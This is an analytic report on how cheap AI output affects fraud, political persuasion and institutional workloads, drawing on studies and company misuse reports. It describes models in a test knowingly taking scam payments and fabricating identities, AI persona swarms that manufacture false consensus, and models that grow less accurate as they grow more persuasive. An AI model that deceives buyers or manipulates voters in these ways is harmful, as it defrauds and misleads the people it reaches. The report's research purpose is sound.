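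The weakest input is the 2.35%, which comes from ordinary online marketing because nobody has a credible figure for fraud. The 54% is also doubtful for a mass campaign. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a later trial in which Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of only 4.5% per email. At that rate, each personalised email in the earlier study would have brought in 14 cents, just enough to cover its costs.

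The trial in California had no human-written emails for comparison, and the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails. The 91 emails written with Meta's AI got eight of the 12 clicks, the 83 written with Grok got three, the 22 written with Claude got one, and those written with GPT and DeepSeek got none. There were too few clicks to rank the models, but nothing in the results suggests that a scammer needed the most capable one.

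Other research reports similar results in less detail. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails made to look internal worked as well as those written by communications professionals. That sample is far larger, and matching professionals is the result that matters for cost. However, *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) calls earlier results on the persuasiveness of AI phishing mixed, and cautions that cheaper messages are not always convincing.

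### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting scams need much more labour than phishing. A scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked workers to talk to the victims.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and winning their trust. This work is almost all text, and much of it follows scripts. Senior staff then take over to extract the money.

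The researchers then tested whether AI could win that trust. Over seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and GPT-4o to keep track of the relationship. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

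The agent's lead over the human partners probably exaggerates its advantage over real scammers. The human partners were university staff who took part during their ordinary working hours and lacked the months of practice and fear of punishment that drive workers in the compounds. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some people may have wanted a productivity app more than a puzzle game. The study required volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so it can't show how many would have ignored the agent's first message. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. The study does support the more modest claim that a model released in early 2025 could pass for a friendly human for a week. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

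### Does a scammer need the best model?

The most recent test covers ten models available in late 2026, though models also played the victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), Squire told each model to act as a seller who offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions did not mention a scam. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Computing for both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

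These rates are weak evidence about real buyers, because Squire wrote the simulated buyers to want the furniture and be open to persuasion, told them they were in a simulation, and had the same model play both sides. The cost is more informative. Four of the models, from DeepSeek, Nvidia, Qwen and Z.ai, cost less than half a cent per payment. If 1 real buyer in 1,000 sent a $35 deposit, each conversation would bring in 3.5 cents on average, at least seven times the computing cost. The seller would still need a marketplace account that the platform didn't delete and a way to receive the money.

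In the test, a model's willingness to scam buyers mattered more than its capability. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models, got an advance payment in only 22% of the conversations in which it played the seller, because it usually agreed to take the money on delivery. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Qwen's model, with only 27 billion parameters, got paid in 74%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got paid in 93%, and when wary buyers wanted proof of identity, it often made up a name or a phone number. In 133 conversations across all the models, the seller recognised the scam, usually in its private reasoning, and took the money anyway.

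A scammer therefore doesn't need a frontier model for cheap, short frauds, and a less restrained model may even work better. Better models could still matter for harder work, such as convincing live video or the final stage of a romance scam, when the target has doubts and a lot of money is at risk. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates consider this stage too critical to automate. By the fixed-model test, most of the fraud in these experiments is scale-driven.

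### What victims report

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)'s Internet Crime Complaint Center, the main source of American fraud figures, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024. Reported losses rose from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. People over 60 reported about $7.7 billion of the losses, 37% more than the year before, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

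For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that referred to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, PPC Land reports. That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", and many victims probably never learn that software wrote the messages. But some complaints may mention AI only because the victim wrongly suspected it or because a fake investment claimed to use it. The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, twice the average in the others. That doesn't show that AI makes thefts larger, because victims may be more likely to notice AI in elaborate scams that involve a cloned voice or a video call.

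Much larger totals circulate, and they are estimates rather than counts.

| Figure | Amount | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Complaints |
| Part of that in complaints that refer to AI | $0.9 billion | Complaints |
| Fraud losses reported to the Federal Trade Commission, 2024 | $12.5 billion | Complaints |
| Commission's estimate of total fraud, 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Reports scaled up for victims who stay silent |
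| Consumer Federation of America's estimate, 2025 | $148.2 billion | FBI figures scaled up |

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) gives the reported total from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) gives the agency's upper estimate, which is about 16 times as large. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, extrapolates its total from the FBI data, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both its overall total and its $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud are seven times the FBI's figures, so its estimate that losses grew by 25.8% adds nothing to the FBI's own figure of 26%. Some fraud goes unreported, but nobody knows whether victims of AI fraud report it more or less often than other victims.

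*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* also attributes more than $17 billion in losses to AI-enabled impersonation scams. That is 19 times the FBI's figure for all AI-related fraud. Even if the $17 billion figure is worldwide, it should count as unverified.

The FBI's totals don't yet suggest that scammers are mainly using cheap automation to take small sums from many more people. If they were, complaints should have grown faster than losses, but complaints grew by 17% and losses by 26%, so the average loss rose by about 7%. This is weak evidence, because people who lose $35 on a delivery charge seldom report it to the FBI. The AI count is also new, so it can't yet show how fast AI-related fraud is growing.

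### What criminals are using AI for

Hughes, Collier and Thomas studied criminals' use of AI for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found much interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners still preferred ready-made tools, and most people who used AI to write code were already skilled. AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already automated, such as search engine fraud and networks of fake social media accounts, and in some romance scams. Most users relied on ordinary commercial products, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that the developers' safeguards and crowded criminal markets were limiting new harms.

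The forum study deliberately leaves out organised crime groups, which run the scam compounds. Gressel and colleagues found much wider use of AI in the compounds. All 34 insiders they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies. Some syndicates were testing ways for one worker to handle many conversations at once, but nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The researchers recruited interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the sample may not represent the whole industry.

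OpenAI reports that it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks that used its models, and Anthropic describes similar work, according to Heiding and Lermen. These reports confirm that criminals try to use commercial models, but they don't show how many networks the companies missed or how much money the networks stole. The companies also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

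### Cheap labour, scarce accounts and automated defences

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the compounds had not automated more because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. Squire notes that United Nations investigators estimate criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of people into this work. That cost advantage is shrinking as agents become cheaper to run. A half-cent sale of garden furniture isn't a fair guide to the cost of automating a courtship that lasts for weeks, but the insiders were describing 2024 and 2025, when prices were considerably higher. Police raids also make compounds riskier, while a syndicate can run software from anywhere. Gressel and colleagues therefore expect the early stages to be fully automated eventually, but they warn that this would not immediately free the people now held in the compounds.

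Moving the money is a more lasting obstacle. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley wrote in 2016 that a mule could handle one or two transfers before payments started to bounce, and that recruiting mules, not stealing passwords, limited the business. Suppose a gang has 100 mules and uses each one twice. It can receive 200 payments, which at 1 success in 1,000 takes 200,000 calls. Automation cuts the cost of those calls from $400,000 to $10,000, but the gang can't receive more payments by making another million calls unless it finds more mules. It could, however, use the extra calls to choose richer victims.

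This limit has weakened where payments are hard to reverse. Cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half of the total, according to beSpacific. Victims also increasingly authorise the transfers themselves, which makes the payments look legitimate. In 2023 the three largest banks that own Zelle, an American payment service, reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time, according to a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. That figure measures refunds rather than reversed payments, but it suggests that victims seldom get their money back after approving a payment.

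Defenders can automate too. When Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails of several types, it judged 97% of them suspicious and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate emails. Eighteen is far too few to test a filter, because a model that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of them. In an ordinary inbox, that error rate would produce hundreds of false warnings alongside a few real ones.

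Long-running scams are harder to catch because almost every message is harmless. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial conversations for each type of scam and ran them through three companies' moderation tools. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency. None of the tools correctly identified any romance scams, and the few messages they flagged were innocent. The researchers recommend software that looks for patterns in a relationship over weeks, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

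Some defenders send agents to pose as victims, which is called scambaiting. Every fake victim takes up a scammer's time, so by Herley's reasoning it makes real victims more expensive to find. This works best against human scammers and would achieve little against an agent whose conversations cost half a cent each. Fake victims can still hurt scammers by collecting the account details they hand out. If a bank uses those details to close a mule's account before real victims pay into it, the gang loses something it can't replace by running more copies of a model.

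## Can mass-produced persuasion change opinions and elections?

A scammer can profit from one victim in several thousand, but a propagandist who wants to swing a national election has to change many votes in the same direction. The campaign has to produce messages, get people to read them, and change readers' minds. Running more copies of a model makes messages almost free to produce, but it helps much less with getting them read, because voters have limited time and interest. Researchers have good evidence that a conversation with a model can move political attitudes further than a conversation with a skilled person. However, none of their experiments measured votes in a real election.

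### Producing messages and finding readers

A rough formula combines the three steps:

people persuaded = people approached × share who engage × share of those who change their minds.

If a campaign approaches 1 million people, 1% of them engage and 5% of those change their minds, it persuades 500 people. Writing the messages for a tenth of the price doesn't change that number unless the campaign spends the savings on approaching more people. A model that was twice as persuasive would raise it to 1,000, and getting 10% of people to engage instead of 1% would raise it to 5,000. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) call engaging with a message "receive" and being persuaded by it "accept", following the political scientist John Zaller. They criticise earlier research on AI for measuring only acceptance, among people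 who had already received the message.

AI makes persuasive material cheaper to produce, which helps some campaigns. Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, mentions foreign intelligence services that were limited by the languages their staff could write, and poorly funded challengers who couldn't afford advertisements or a team to talk with voters. AI saves little on simple falsehoods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examines uses of AI that WIRED collected from elections around the world in 2024. Half of them were not deceptive, and people could have made similar versions of the rest cheaply without AI.

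### A coordinated group of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious use of cheap production, the "malicious AI swarm". This is a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal on several platforms, adapt to how people respond, and need little human oversight.

Suppose an operator uses a group of AI agents to make voters distrust an election commission. The agents map who talks to whom on a social network and pick communities that look receptive. Each of their personas joins one of these communities with its own face, slang and posting hours, and chats about football or schools for weeks before mentioning the commission. The agents then try many versions of an accusation against it and share the ones that get the most response with the rest of the group. They also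 like and answer one another's posts.

Schroeder and colleagues worry particularly about false consensus, because people often base their opinions on what others seem to think. If 6 of the 20 real comments in a discussion express distrust of the commission, distrust looks like a minority view, at 30%. If one operator then uses 15 personas to post a comment each in agreement, the share rises to 21 of 35, or 60%. No single comment has to be persuasive, because readers mistake the operator's 15 comments for 15 independent judgements.

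Platforms have usually caught networks of fake accounts by looking for ones that behave too much alike. Personas that write in different styles at different times would be harder to spot, and Schroeder and colleagues expect defences to make such campaigns riskier and more expensive, but not to stop them. Most of their account is a forecast, and they present the harms as conditional. Computing costs aren't much of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation with a model from 2024 or 2025, and at that price 1,000 personas could each hold 20 conversations a day for a total of about $1,000 a day.

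### Does a bigger model persuade better?

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that training compute matters less than how a developer or user adapts a model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no such conversation, which doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

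The researchers then varied the model's size, instructions and post-training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, post-training adjusts how it responds.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
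| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

A hundredfold increase in compute would thus add slightly less than OpenAI gained by changing GPT-4o's post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained themselves. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, 2024), an earlier study of single messages, found that the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models at most a tenth of their size.

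The fixed-model test leads to a similar conclusion. Ten times the training compute would make the average conversation about a sixth more persuasive, while ten times as many conversations with the same model could persuade ten times as many people, if enough people were willing to talk. Size still matters somewhat. When the researchers gave open-weight models identical post-training, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points. In later experiments with six models, Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, consistently did best.

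Small models can also match larger ones in persuasiveness. Having a second model pick the best reply raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. This understates what they would need, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured. A propagandist would need substitutes for that model and its training data, but neither requires a model more capable than those that already exist.

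Making the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the later GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

For Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. The human persuaders included:

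- 132 members of the public.
- 87 of the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

Most of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The models raised it by about 13 points. Forty-three debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

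The models seem to have won by writing more. They sent an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a model down and shortened its replies to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner had made false claims.

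Writing quickly at length doesn't require a frontier model, so this explanation fits the weak effect of model size. If it is right, the advantage would probably be smaller on social media, where posts are short and few people would read 294 words from a stranger. The experiment tested only text from strangers, and a friend, a doctor or a politician speaking in person might be more persuasive than the debaters were.

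In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI models raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, in experiments with 14,779 people overall. But it found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A 13-point shift in agreement is therefore a poor basis for predicting votes, and giving away part of a small bonus is a much easier decision than switching parties.

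### How long the effect lasts, and on whom

Much of the change fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that the effects of a chatbot and of a video of a teacher on attitudes to immigration policy both fell by a little over 40% in five weeks. In the 2026 study, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The extra donations had also disappeared four and a half months later, when people who had talked with the model or the canvassers gave no more of a new bonus than the control group did.

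An effect that disappears within a year could still matter if the conversation took place in the week before a vote. A campaign might also talk to the same people again, but the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or only keep it from fading.

It is harder to know whether the participants resemble ordinary voters. They had signed up to an online survey site, and those in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour. Their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. People who see a political message on their phones can ignore it, and usually have other things they would rather read. Participants could leave after two exchanges and most stayed, so many people may find such conversations interesting once they start, but the experiments provide little evidence about who would start one outside a study.

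Chen and colleagues placed advertisements on Meta's platforms, one of which offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. The people who came from Meta also engaged less than the paid survey participants. The advertisements came from a university, and people may be even less willing to talk to a political campaign.

### The price of a changed mind

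Chen and colleagues used these trials to estimate the cost per person persuaded. They divided the cost of each conversation by 0.05, assuming that 5 in 100 people who talked with the chatbot would still hold the new view weeks later, as in their survey experiment.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
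| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement that offers $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, lowest expert guess | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advertisement, median expert guess | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

The last row repeats the calculation with a different assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. They used the lowest answer, 1%, although the median was 14%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well it would work. The comparison therefore shows that chatbots might be cheaper than advertisements under assumptions that favour chatbots. If the median expert is right, advertisements are several times cheaper.

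Computing made up only 5 cents of the $3.68 cost per person persuaded, so even free inference would cut that cost by little more than 1%. Nearly all the rest was spent getting people to reply. Falling computing prices make fraud more profitable, but they make much less difference to a campaign that has to buy its audience.

Such a campaign would also change few opinions. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 opinions, or 1 for every 2,300 people. In a district of 100,000 voters, that is about 44 people. Even if the chatbot were three times as persuasive, the campaign would win over about 130, enough to decide only an extremely close race. These figures count people who come to support a policy, and changing their choice of candidate may be harder.

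### Campaigns that AI companies found

Reports from the companies whose models propagandists use describe a lot of content but little sign that it reaches an audience. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

One customer, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted them. The operators switched political sides depending on who paid them. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a measure of influence operations published by the Brookings Institution, meaning that it used several platforms but did not spread beyond its own accounts. The campaign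 was much cruder than the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. On one day, its sites published almost identical articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

An Istanbul company came closer, using Claude to build a platform for manipulating politics in Malaysia. The platform had about 1,000 fake accounts that behaved normally for a time before being put to use, and it held data on millions of voters across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Users could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts should get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Anthropic found no evidence that this campaign had reached real communities either. The platform's own dashboards showed millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and views from fake accounts don't directly persuade anyone.

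The exceptions relied on existing audiences. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station that investigators say the Wagner mercenary group founded. Local news outlets also carried the material. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Four. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write articles and broadcast captions. The reach Anthropic could confirm for this work ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to material that aired on television.

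OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute with a website full of expert articles and an index that ranked countries by sovereignty. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it. Typical posts got few views, though some linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, and OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. OpenAI checked 36 of the website's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere.

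These companies see a campaign while its operators are writing, often before it has found an audience, so their reports probably understate what a campaign could achieve if nobody stopped it. As with fraud, the reports also miss operators who use open-weight models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic says that some banned or blocked users have moved to open-source models. Mali's government, for example, ended up running a surveillance platform locally on other models. Apart from one case of copying its models' abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and were limited by a lack of readers.

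### Is attention the real limit?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The large effects predicted for 2024 did not appear, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. They point out that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise recommends studying why people want misinformation instead of how much of it others produce. On this view, voters already have more political material than they can read, and another million articles would mostly compete with one another for attention.

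Russia's Twitter campaign before the 2016 American election supports the sceptics. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human operators, limits that AI would remove. But producing content faster would not obviously have reached more people if most of it kept going to the same few. The campaign may have aimed to spread distrust rather than change votes, and distrust is harder to measure.

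Evidence from 2024 is less informative about agents that can hold thousands of conversations at once. A fake news site has to attract readers, while an agent can reply to people where they are already talking. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly now use AI to reply when a voter writes back. A volunteer can keep up only a few conversations at a time. An agent removes the labour cost of holding a conversation and some of the cost of starting one, though the voter still has to spend the time. The agent also needs working accounts, which platforms may make harder to get by checking that a person is behind each one.

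Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments make the strongest case that AI persuades well, accept much of this. They note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach can matter more. But they doubt that people will protect themselves by ignoring messages from AI. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive, and Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI.

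Some harms don't depend on winning voters' attention. Thousands of personas could send a journalist or a local official abuse that looks spontaneous, and the target may withdraw from public life before investigators can prove that the attack was automated. Propagandists can also write for software. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at programs that collect text for training language models, so a falsehood could later appear in a chatbot's answers.

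Companies that run popular chatbots have the easiest access to readers. Hundreds of millions of people talk with these systems every week, sometimes about politics, and the companies don't have to buy advertisements to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. A slight bias across these voluntary conversations could affect more people than any of the fake networks that the companies have exposed, and it would give those companies some of the influence over culture and government that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes people losing. Outside researchers would find the bias difficult to detect, because in any one answer it might look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

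## What happens when institutions and markets fill with AI output and AI agents?

Institutions can't always ignore what they receive the way voters can ignore propaganda. A court has to deal with every lawsuit, and a software project that ignores security reports may leave its users open to attack. People can use AI to write such documents much faster than staff can read them. Institutions can use AI to do the reading, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. AI agents that deal with one another can also produce results that none of their owners wanted.

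### How a queue grows

For an office with one reviewer, where items arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average time to a decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals).

Suppose the reviewer can handle 100 items in an eight-hour day, or one item every five minutes or so.

| Arrivals a day | Average time to a decision | Average number of items in the office |
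|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 1 hour 36 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 8 hours | 99 |

Going from 95 items to 99 adds only 4% to the work but makes everyone wait five times as long, because a reviewer who is busy nearly all the time has little spare time to clear a backlog.

At 100 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the queue doesn't settle at an average length. Above 100 the backlog grows every day, as it did at the office that could read 1,000 complaints a day and received 1,100. An institution that can't hire another reviewer has to turn items away, spend less time on each, or let the delay discourage people from submitting them.

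### Security reports to the curl project

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and Apple has included it in every version of macOS since 2001. The project used to pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to people who reported security flaws. During 2025 it received more and more AI-written junk. LWN, a news site about free software, describes how Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried to stop it. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could simply open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough, and the project closed the bounty at the start of February 2026.

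The junk reports stopped, but Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Almost all of them showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. About 15% to 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). That works out to about one real vulnerability a week, plus six or more other reports that somebody still had to read.

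Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that curl would refuse vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026) he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers had expected an avalanche of reports when they reopened, but they received seven in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 8 August 2026. He did not know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause. By October he was preparing a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one rated "high", a rating the project had used only twice since 2021.

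The flood of reports probably made curl safer, since the project fixed real flaws that criminals might otherwise have found first. Millions of users benefit, while a few maintainers do the extra work. The junk reports of 2025 fit the fixed-model test for a scale-driven risk, because people needed only easily generated, plausible text to produce them. Better tools also contributed to the good reports of 2026, so the later congestion is only partly scale-driven.

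### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts can't close for a month, and only Congress can add permanent judges. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. People without lawyers filed an average of 23,210 cases a year from 2005 to 2022 and 41,490 in the 2025 fiscal year. Their share of all cases rose to 16.8%, after two decades at about 11%. The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs, mostly in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint. Patent cases, which need long expert work, hardly changed.

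The courts also had more to do in each case. In the second quarter of 2025, the average case without a lawyer produced 23.3 docket entries (motions, responses, orders and the like) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Together with the larger number of cases, this raised the total number of entries per court by 158%. Yet the cases took no longer to resolve than those filed from 2015 to 2019. Either the courts had spare capacity, or their staff worked harder or gave each case less attention, but the data don't show which.

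A court's reputation for speed can also attract a flood of filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes the federal court in Vermont, where filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new cases asked the court to make the immigration agency decide a stalled application. Online guides recommended drafting the complaint with Microsoft's AI assistant and filing it in Vermont because the court was known to be quick.

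Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the national increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began rising in 2021, two years before the most capable chatbots spread, and household debt was growing at the same time. In 2025 the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. Growing debt and weaker enforcement plausibly caused some of the increase, particularly in debt cases.

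The Georgetown response is less convincing on the direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints and found machine-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. The response objects that such detectors are unreliable, but this one flagged only 1 of 800 complaints written before 2023, so false alarms on ordinary legal prose can't explain the rise. The detector may well have missed text that people had reworded. However, plaintiffs who used AI to write their complaints might have sued without it.

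Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same increase among plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million filings. This confirms the rise but doesn't establish its cause. State courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases, may be seeing more AI use. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports on a Stanford study that calibrated its detectors for legal documents. The study found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection cases.

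Some of the extra work comes from errors. When a language model invents a court decision that sounds real, the opposing lawyers and the judge have to search for a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of such incidents. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* gives a later count of 1,600.

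Many of the new plaintiffs presumably have good claims and couldn't afford a lawyer. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of the cases, so a rule that simply reduced the number of filings would shut out some people who deserved to win.

### Papers, job applications and public comments

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that September submissions rose from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then to 40,363 in 2026. If submissions had kept growing at the earlier rate of just under 10% a year, there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026, roughly 15,600 fewer than arXiv received. Nobody has shown how many of the extra submissions were bad, or how many were written mainly by AI. The September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support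 tickets for staff and moderators.

The server has responded by penalizing authors and limiting submissions. Since May 2026 it has threatened a one-year ban for authors who leave clear traces of unchecked AI text, such as invented references (ETV Bharat, 2026). After the ban, a journal or conference has to accept an author's work before the server will. This shifts some of the checking to peer reviewers, who already have their own backlogs. In October the server introduced a limit on how often anyone may submit, which it calls a stopgap. Smaller publishers faced the problem earlier. Shah and Levy recall that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023, when it was receiving five times the usual number.

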